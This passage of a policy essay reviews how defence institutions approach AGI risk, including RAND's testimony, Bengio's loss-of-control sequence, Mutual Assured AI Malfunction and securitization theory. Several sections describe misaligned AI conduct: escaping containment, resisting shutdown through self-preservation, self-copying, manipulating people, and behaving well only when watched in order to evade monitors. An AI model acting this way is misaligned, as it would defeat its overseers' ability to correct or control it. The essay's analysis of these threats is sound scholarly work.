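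Zweibelson proposes "techno-eschatology" in its place, adapting the idea from Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who described philosophies in which history leads to one final battle. Zweibelson thinks AGI might bring the last war by ending humanity's ability to wage another. It could win without fighting, by corrupting a society's sense of what is real. In one of his scenarios, 80 per cent of Taiwan's citizens suddenly lose the will to resist China, and the rest seem to be mostly people who use computers and social media less.

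His practical advice is more conventional. He wants the "Free World" to guard its laboratories, restrict exports of advanced chips and reach AGI first. Following *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that a lead of one or two years over China could leave time to reduce the risks. He also concedes that fear of losing could make democracies reckless, and that the winner's own AGI might destroy it. He does not explain how a government would know when to stop racing and use its lead to work on safety.

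Sullivan and Zweibelson expressed their own views, and neither essay is military doctrine. The essays show that officers can take up the argument, but they add little evidence that its premises are true.

### RAND's five problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) makes a case for planning that a senator could accept without believing an apocalyptic theory. Jim Mitre is a vice president at RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. He gave this testimony to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. He gave no probability for AGI, arguing only that it was plausible and that its consequences would be profound enough to plan for.

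The first problem Mitre describes is "wonder weapons". AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in cyberspace. Nuclear strategists have worried about disarming first strikes since the early Cold War. The idea resembles Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage but is smaller in scale, because Mitre is concerned only with the military balance in important regions.

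AGI might also cause systemic shifts in power by changing whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise decisions. These are ordinary questions for defence analysts. Mitre draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. If that holds for AGI, a six-month lead in developing it may matter less than Bostrom's account implies.

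The third problem is that AGI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or dangerous computer malware. Mitre calls such a system a "malicious mentor" that would explain each step and put it in context. He accepts that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, but warns that AI agents may also do some of the work. Counter-terrorism officials worried about this long before modern AI, and AI safety researchers share the concern. The usual threat model still applies because a human attacker supplies the intent.

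The fourth problem, artificial entities, is the only one that comes distinctively from the AI safety literature. A misaligned AGI might escape the computer system that holds it and resist attempts to switch it off. On loss of control, Mitre cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony. Mitre adopts the claims about misalignment and escape from correction, but does not say that the loss of control would be permanent or mention human extinction.

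The last problem Mitre describes is instability. States racing towards AGI might start the war they hoped to deter, and their beliefs about a rival's progress could matter as much as its actual progress. Scholars of international relations would recognise this as a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and provoke them to respond. Bostrom discusses similar problems in his work on races.

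This list makes it easier for officials to take loss of control seriously, because it puts it beside dangers that defence planners already consider. But it may also make loss of control easier to neglect, because the other four problems all involve human rivals or attackers, and an agency short of money can work on those and still say it is preparing for AGI.

Progress on one problem could also make another worse. In a recorded summary of his testimony, Mitre advises the government to understand the technology, look for military uses (including routes to a wonder weapon), and plan for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese lead. A rival that learned of the search for a wonder weapon would have more reason to fear a first strike. Mitre warned of such trade-offs in a later talk, according to a summary by the research firm NSI (2025).

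Some of RAND's later work focuses more on getting through the transition safely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes. The strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that benefiting from AI requires people to keep meaningful agency as they live alongside it, and the major powers to have a security order stable enough to make that possible.

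### The scientists' case

*Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio's paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a US security policy forum, explains the mechanism behind the fourth problem. A machine might resist control even when nobody has asked it to, because it can achieve almost any long-term goal more reliably if it keeps running. Self-preservation can therefore emerge as a step towards other goals. The system might then copy itself onto poorly protected computers and influence people through persuasion, threats or cyberattacks. Once robots could do the physical work it depended on, it might try to eliminate humans, perhaps with a virus.

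Planners can use this sequence without settling how likely it is, because they can watch for or interrupt each step. Bengio argues for caution even if catastrophe is improbable. He cites a survey of nearly 3,000 people who had published machine-learning papers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The astronomical argument would still hold at a far lower probability, though a survey of opinion cannot show that the opinion is right.

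Bengio describes four threats: rogue AI, adversaries armed with AGI, damage to democracy, and a concentration of power that no law could check. He warns that racing to beat an adversary could make the other three worse. He wants governments to have much more insight into AI companies and control over them, possibly by bringing the leading projects under a secure public umbrella. He also calls for treaties and for reliable technology to verify them, which he says does not yet exist.

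Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that defence planning has depended on weapons building keeping pace with scientific progress, which AI has sped up. They calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold already does. Meanwhile, the Navy expects to keep its new Columbia-class submarines in service until late this century.

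They take as their model the early nuclear age, when governments built up deterrence, civil defence and controls on the spread of weapons, and rival powers cooperated on some of these measures. For AI, they want the nuclear weapons laboratories to run large numbers of AI agents on the laboratories' own supercomputers, because they see no other way to learn what an adversary's agents might discover.

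### What these institutions can offer

Together, these writers make a good case. Security institutions already prepare for disasters that may never happen, and keep nuclear forces that they hope never to use. They also hold secrets that the work requires. Only someone who knows how a nuclear weapon works can judge whether an AI model's advice on building one is any good, and a warning about a foreign project may depend on a spy. These institutions can also act fast because they have staff on duty all night and some legal powers already in place. That speed would matter most in an AI takeoff of months or less.

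The secrets are mostly about weapons and enemies, however, and AI companies know far more about the most capable models than security institutions do. Generous and colleagues complain that in 2025 the national security community could hardly use those models for its most important work, because it lacked computing power and its purchasing was slow.

Security institutions also act at uneven speeds. A duty officer can wake a minister in minutes, but the first Columbia-class submarine will take about 11 years to build, and modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. These institutions are fast only with tools they already have, so someone has to pay for those tools in advance. Generous and colleagues say that governments have long been deeply reluctant to spend scarce money on threats that may not materialise.

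### A threat with no hostile state behind it

Loss of control is the hardest case for this view because threat assessments usually begin with an adversary's capability and intent. Eshelman and Derrick suggest a substitute for intent, drawing on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. He argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to use resources efficiently, avoid losing them, acquire more, and look for better ways to reach the goal. An analyst could therefore ask what goal a system has and what would help it reach that goal, without attributing malice to it.

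In some respects, a rogue AI's behaviour is easier to study than a foreign leader's intentions. Generous and colleagues propose that researchers observe a rogue AI in realistic conditions on a powerful computer cut off from all networks. But they point out that developers train AI on published methods for detecting malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an adversary the war plans. A system that had learned those methods might behave well only while someone was watching.

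Deterrence is a bigger difficulty because it requires an opponent that can perceive a threat, weigh it and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. Generous and colleagues doubt that an uncontrolled AI would respond this way, and think sanctions, lawsuits and even force might stop working once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power. They may be slightly too pessimistic, since a system that acts to preserve itself has something to lose. But a threat to destroy it is not very credible if nobody knows where all its copies are.

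Without deterrence, planners would have to rely on detection, containment and recovery. Generous and colleagues recommend monitoring, better secrecy about countermeasures, and dedicated teams with resources already in place, but they do not describe what the teams would do. Presumably the teams would look for copies, disconnect computers and restore damaged networks, much as they would after a large cyberattack. They would also need permission to act in other countries, or inside a private company at home.

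Such teams could be valuable against a dangerous but limited system, but they would be of little use against the superintelligence in Sullivan's essay, which no barrier can stop. Security institutions can therefore plan a response to a loss of control that people could still reverse, including one that caused a global catastrophe. For an existential loss of control, the useful work has to come before anyone builds the system. That means inspecting companies, setting conditions on development and negotiating treaties, as Bengio proposes. A defence ministry rarely has the authority to do these things alone.

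### Asteroids and pandemics as precedents

Sullivan compares complacency about AI to complacency about nuclear deterrence, epidemics and climate change, all of which already had a place in American security strategy. Planetary defence, the effort to protect the Earth from asteroids, is a clearer precedent because it involves no enemy. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

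Governments can evidently prepare for a very unlikely global disaster that nobody intends. They plan for asteroid strikes, although an asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth only roughly once in half a million years, a chance of about one in 5,000 per century. But they have mostly given this kind of work to civilian bodies. NASA leads on asteroids, and health ministries usually lead on pandemics, so these precedents support planning by governments more than planning by armed forces or intelligence agencies.

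Sceptics reply that scientists have measured how often these hazards occurred in the past. Astronomers can date craters, count asteroids and calculate orbits decades ahead. Epidemiologists can study the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, as well as Covid-19. There is no such record for superintelligence. The estimate of one in 5,000 for an asteroid rests on physical evidence, while the one in ten that many AI researchers give for extinction is a judgment about something that has never happened.

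Asteroids and ordinary pandemics do have base rates, but requiring one would rule out much of the planning that security institutions already do. They planned throughout the Cold War for a nuclear exchange between superpowers, which had no base rate, and they plan for engineered pandemics, which also have none. A base rate also does not guarantee a good plan. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its planners had concentrated on influenza.

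Nuclear planners knew how the disaster would work because they had tested the bombs and measured the damage. Less is known about how AI would cause one. Generous and colleagues cite research in which models deceived their overseers or showed some of the abilities needed to copy themselves without help. Such research makes parts of Bengio's sequence testable, but it cannot establish that a far more capable system would complete the rest.

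The more serious problem with the precedents is that the incentives differ. Nobody makes money or gains a military advantage by steering an asteroid towards the Earth, so governments only have to pay for telescopes and spacecraft. Pandemics are a closer match, because research on dangerous pathogens has medical uses and some states have tried to turn diseases into weapons. The conflict of incentives is sharper still with AI, because a defence ministry would be helping to restrain a technology it also wants to acquire before its rivals do.

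## The view that states will treat it as a problem of deterrence

A defence ministry may be able to threaten a laboratory in another country even though it cannot regulate it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its strategy on that possibility, and is the fullest attempt so far to restate existential risk from AI in terms that strategists already use. Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

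The central idea of this view is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

### From fear of a rival to a threat of sabotage

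The argument begins with a rival whose project is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including states that had no part in building it. Other states are in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project without first settling which outcome is more likely.

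Treating the risk as a problem of deterrence avoids the difficulty that a misaligned AI has no hostile state behind it, because the focus is on the project that might produce the AI. That project has a hostile state behind it, as well as buildings, staff and a power supply, which military planners know how to think about.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A state that powerful could break its promise without penalty, so its rivals would have to act before it acquired superintelligence.

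Hendrycks and Khoja think states could sabotage a rival's AI projects. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A government that understands this should expect sabotage if it bids for dominance, and may therefore decide not to.

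The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A state would start by spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a model's training. The next steps are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis explains that each step gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder step was enough.

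Hendrycks and colleagues expect this stand-off to be stable only if states work to maintain it. Governments would have to tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, and learn to distinguish those from data centres that only run consumer services. They would avoid burying or fortifying their own projects, and would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. Eventually inspections would supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja say the arrangement needs to last only some years, until states can replace it with a verifiable one.

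Two other aims accompany deterrence. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, much as governments try to track nuclear material. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and reducing dependence on chips from Taiwan.

These aims sometimes conflict with deterrence. Strong security keeps a model away from terrorists, but it also keeps out the foreign spies and saboteurs on whom MAIM relies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, notes that people who favour MAIM might not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. Competitiveness is also a problem for deterrence, because a rival may not be able to tell whether a state is trying to keep up or to win.

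### When sabotage looks better than waiting

A threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it would rather carry it out than wait. The following example and its numbers are invented.

State B is watching a project in State A. B's analysts see a 40 per cent chance that the project will reach superintelligence well before B does. If that happens, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that A loses control, with disastrous results for everyone. If A keeps control, they think there is an even chance that it subjugates B. B considers subjugation, a disaster caused by AI, and nuclear war equally ruinous. If it waits, its chance of ruin is:

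0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.24, or 24 per cent

B could instead launch a cyberattack, which has a 50 per cent chance of ending the danger and a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. Its chance of ruin would then be:

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.24) = 0.164, or about 16 per cent

A missile strike would be more effective, with an 80 per cent chance of ending the danger, but it has a 30 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. B therefore prefers a cyberattack to waiting, and waiting to a missile strike. If A can work this out, it has a reason to slow down. But the answer changes with B's beliefs:

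| What B believes | Chance of ruin if B waits | After a cyberattack | After a missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | 24% | 16% | 33% |
| A cyberattack has only a 10% chance of ending the danger | 24% | 26% | 33% |
| The project has only a 10% chance of getting there first | 6% | 8% | 31% |
| The project has an 80% chance of getting there first, and a cyberattack has only a 10% chance of ending the danger | 48% | 46% | 37% |

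If B doubts either A's project or B's own hackers, it waits, and its threat is empty. If the project alarms B and it has no faith in its hackers, it fires missiles.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has estimated how likely MAIM is to work between the United States and China. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The probabilities are one researcher's judgments, but Delaney treats MAIM as a serious possibility, whereas Hendrycks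 and colleagues present it as the situation that AI powers are already in.

### Whether a rival could see enough

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a state could misread a rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and trigger an attack. Or they might miss a new design for AI models and find out too late that China had won.

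Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less than leading American models cost. Spying would help, but it creates new suspicion, because a spy who can measure a laboratory's progress may also be able to steal its methods.

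Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis of MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to make the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would misread each other even without MAIM. But a misreading does more harm if both sides have already decided to attack a certain kind of project, so MAIM requires better intelligence than an ordinary rivalry does.

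### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. At that point a small lead could grow very quickly, and people would have the least control over the result.

Deterrence is difficult here because AI can take over research a little at a time, and no single step seems worth a war. Strategists call this salami slicing. It has already started, since AI systems now do part of the research.

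Defenders of MAIM answer that a threat can work without a precise line. Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet the risk probably makes Russia more careful. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of American generals, who have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive such an attack would have to be.

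That example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, cite a similar threat in the 2018 review of US nuclear policy as a reason for China to hesitate before attacking an American data centre. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may also protect AI projects.

Abecassis of MIRI warns that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but a line there would prevent advanced AI altogether, along with its benefits, and states would have to accept that loss long before the danger was obvious.

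### Whether sabotage would buy enough time

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat is credible. They think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Subtler attacks may not achieve much. Developers watch training closely and can restore a saved version of a model if something goes wrong. Abecassis of MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

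MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, which works by convincing an opponent that its plan will fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make an opponent regret even a successful plan. If sabotage only causes delay, denial is weak, because a state that expected to win control of the world would probably accept the delay. The threat would then have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which are more likely to lead to war.

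Rehman and colleagues also object that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its project and hope to keep it, since giving it up would mean roughly the same loss. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, it might choose less risky methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Delaney adds that an attacker could insert hidden malicious code into a rival's AI, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the rival afraid to use the system for military purposes.

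How much a delay helps depends on the danger. If the leading state is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back six months, it loses its lead and most of the threat of domination disappears. But the same delay only postpones a loss of control by six months, unless somebody uses the time to make the system safer.

### Whether it would lead to war

The invented State B turned to missiles when it was alarmed and its cyberattacks no longer worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, fear that real states would do the same. As AI projects become more valuable, their owners will protect them better, perhaps with AI systems that find and fix software flaws. If covert sabotage stops working, ballistic missiles may be the only way left to deter a rival. A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced model was inside.

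A state close to success would also have a reason to hurry, since a superintelligence might let it block any attack. Rehman and colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models, and an agreed ladder of steps short of war would give them an alternative. Rehman and colleagues had also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, but Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence because they see the state bidding for total power as the aggressor. Governments currently see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to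 change, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons for and against expecting a preventive attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself, especially during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

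Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and nobody has the evidence to settle the question. They also point out that MAIM can work only if key officials on both sides already believe in it. A government that has never taken superintelligence seriously will not recognise its own project as a provocation, and may mistake the first act of sabotage for the start of an unrelated war.

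### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would very probably survive and very probably reach their targets. The weapons do not act by themselves, and both sides understand all this. AI rivalry clearly lacks some of these features and may lack the others.

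Hendrycks and Khoja think the conditions for mutual assured destruction (MAD) are the wrong test for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before a rival's project succeeds. They argue that sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible, and that MAIM doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

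The reply is fair, but it removes most of the reassurance that comes from the name's similarity to MAD. If MAIM works differently from MAD, decades without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. MAD discouraged a first strike because enough weapons would survive it to retaliate, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to one.

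Mazarr instead proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, keep up with it, and make its own data centres and society harder to damage. Mazarr's RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the AI industry more resilient. Measures such as dispersing and fortifying data centres would increase stability under Mazarr's scheme but reduce it under MAIM, so a government has to choose between the two schemes before it builds them.

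The choice depends mostly on the speed of takeoff. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single step giving one side total dominance. He is more worried about a series of limited disasters, such as a terrorist attack with a new pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little about those. If he is right, resilience is the better investment. If one side instead gets far ahead within a few months, a promise not to attack would matter most then, but would also be hardest to keep.

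### What survives the translation

Security planners can express the fear of a rival's dominance in strategic language almost unchanged. In the invented example, suppose B's analysts had never heard of misalignment and put the chance of A losing control at zero. B's chance of ruin would be 20 per cent if it waited and about 15 per cent if it launched a cyberattack, so it would still attack. A ministry can therefore adopt MAIM without accepting any of AI safety researchers' claims about misalignment. This makes the strategy easier to promote, but a ministry that adopted it for that reason might do little about the danger that worried those researchers.

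As Delaney notes, a state's risk of domination depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's. The risk of losing control depends instead on how capable and well aligned the systems are, whoever is ahead. If the United States and China advanced side by side, each would have less reason to fear or sabotage the other, but both might still be building systems that nobody could control.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state in a race may tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of its own AI because it is more afraid of losing the race. Under MAIM, the restraint comes from a rival that objects. But the rival can see the project only from outside, and the state would have a strong reason to hide any sign that its system was resisting control, since admitting it might provoke an attack.

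Deterrence could even make misalignment worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states in a stand-off would want AI systems built to defeat an enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power. Deterrence might also give researchers more time to learn how to align them, and the two philosophers do not claim to know which effect would be larger.

This reasoning has no obvious place for future people. B treated its own subjugation as at least as bad as human extinction. Someone who gave future generations full weight would usually consider extinction far worse, and might accept a foreign power's dominance to make extinction slightly less likely, if that dominance was temporary. A defence ministry would be very unlikely to recommend this.

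The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed attacks on data centres two years before MAIM. According to MIRI, which he co-founded, he called in 2023 for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI and wanted the states that joined to be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. The moratorium would also bind those states' own laboratories, even if they were far ahead of their rivals. Under MAIM, a state holds back its own project mainly because a rival might attack it, so a state that no longer feared its rivals could go ahead.

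## The view that security institutions will turn it into a race

A ministry could adopt Mutual Assured AI Malfunction without ever having heard of misalignment. Some scholars of international relations and AI governance expect governments to be similarly selective with the whole argument about existential risk, which holds that superintelligence would bring enormous power and that nobody may be able to control it. They predict that governments will act on the claim about power, which is a reason to get there before a rival, something defence ministries know how to go about. They expect governments to neglect the claim about danger, which is a reason to hold back and perhaps to trust the rival to do the same. Warnings about AI would then help to start a race that makes it more dangerous.

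### How something becomes a security issue

In 2001 terrorists killed about 3,000 people in the United States, and about 42,000 people died on its roads. After the attacks the government invaded Afghanistan, expanded surveillance and held suspects without trial, but it took no emergency measures to reduce road deaths.

The political scientist Ole Wæver began developing securitization theory in the late 1980s to explain how an issue acquires this special status. In the theory, someone with authority declares that something people value, called the referent object, faces a threat to its survival. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, or at least does not resist it, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would rule out. The threat need not be real for the claim to succeed, and audiences may reject warnings about real threats.

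The referent object is usually a state. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) added the idea of macrosecuritization for appeals on a larger scale, such as the defence of a whole civilisation. In the debate about AI, the word usually means securitization on behalf of humanity. Earlier work on the theory had concentrated on states, partly because states easily cast each other as threats and partly because it is hard to find an audience for appeals on behalf of humanity. Someone who warns of a danger to humanity has no equivalent of the legislature that a president can ask for money to counter a foreign enemy.

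### Why great powers seldom act for humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023 soon after finishing his doctorate, studied why states so often fail to deal with threats to human survival. His dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examines three cases in detail: the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the making of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72), and AI since 2014.

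In each case Sears looked for two competing accounts of what needed protecting. In one, a technology threatens humanity, so states should restrain themselves. In the other, a rival threatens the nation, so the nation needs the technology. The great powers decide which account prevails, because no world body can act for humanity. Sears expected the result to depend on how stable the balance of power is, the influence and interests of the domestic groups promoting each account, and what political leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions favour the national account and fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

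The conditions for AI look poor. China's rise has unsettled the balance of power, and defence ministries, chip makers and AI companies can all gain from a national contest. Yet the heads of several AI companies signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Oil companies never did anything comparable about climate change. Leaders' beliefs could probably change faster than the other conditions.

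The history of the atomic bomb suggests that timing matters as well. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons persist. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at first about whether the bomb threatened humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people saw the danger, states had built their defences around the weapons. Nuclear deterrence also seems to make major war less likely but far worse if it happens, and each generation in turn can see that as a good gamble. AI could become entrenched in the same way if every advance is profitable and adds only a little risk.

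The pattern Sears finds rests on so few cases that it depends heavily on what one counts as success. Belfield (2023), in the tribute *Nathan Sears*, says Sears's dissertation counts biological weapons, nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter as issues on which the great powers did agree to act. He doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention belongs there, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also thinks the limits on missile defences were an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter and find that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far.

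The explanation could also become circular. If a historian infers from states' failure to act that the national account prevailed, the historian cannot then use that account to explain the failure. The historian would need earlier records showing that leaders had already accepted the account.

The success of President Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons may offer little reassurance about AI. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal at the time, and his advisers saw little military use for biological weapons. A government can more easily protect humanity from a weapon its generals can do without, and few generals would say they could do without advanced AI.

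Even successful macrosecuritization might not be safe. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that emergency measures taken in humanity's name could serve whichever powers get to define humanity and its enemies. They also think it matters that existential dangers are often uncertain, distant risks rather than looming threats. Security measures against everything that might one day go wrong have no obvious limit. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that governments should manage AI through ordinary policymaking and avoid routine appeals to security.

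### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024), the best-known case for an American race to superintelligence. He expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows about a year later, and he thinks China is still in contention. If China built superintelligence first, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, it might be able to set up a stable global totalitarian regime. He therefore argues that the United States has to win and stop China from stealing its work. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quotes his warning that leaks to China would be the national security establishment's "single greatest regret before the decade is out".

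Aschenbrenner thinks that aligning a superintelligence is difficult but probably achievable, and he wants the United States to devote a great deal of money and talent to it. He thinks a comfortable lead over China would give researchers time to finish the work.

His fear of China also fits Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which includes a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Some people who want to race are therefore still reasoning about existential risk, but have concluded that the wrong government is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a misaligned machine.

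The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. The top recommendation in its 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked for long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. These measures would speed up the work without helping anyone control the result. The recommendation is a clear example of what the critics predict, though Congress doesn't have to follow it.

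A state might choose to race even if it fully understood the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example that explains its appeal. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead and then either lose control or dominate the United States, and it considers domination as bad as loss of control.

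In this example, the United States cuts its own chance of ruin from 20 to 10 per cent by building superintelligence. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, an assumption Katzke and Futerman do not make. If the United States holds back, the danger to humanity is 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent. If it builds, the danger to humanity is 10 per cent, five times as high, even though the risk to the United States has halved.

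Sears had argued that, on theories in which states put survival first, their failure to remove threats of human extinction is a puzzle, because extinction would end every state. The example removes much of the puzzle, since a government can believe everything AI safety researchers say about misalignment and still race if it thinks a rival is more likely to ruin it than misalignment is.

### The Manhattan Trap

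Katzke and Futerman try to defeat the case for racing on its own terms. They grant the two assumptions it needs:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Its military power would have to grow too quickly for others to keep up, and it would have to be able to overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. States know this, act rationally, and put their own survival first.

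The first danger is war, because if both assumptions are true, China has the same motive to attack an American project as it would under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. American advocates have given China reason for alarm. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written about using AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

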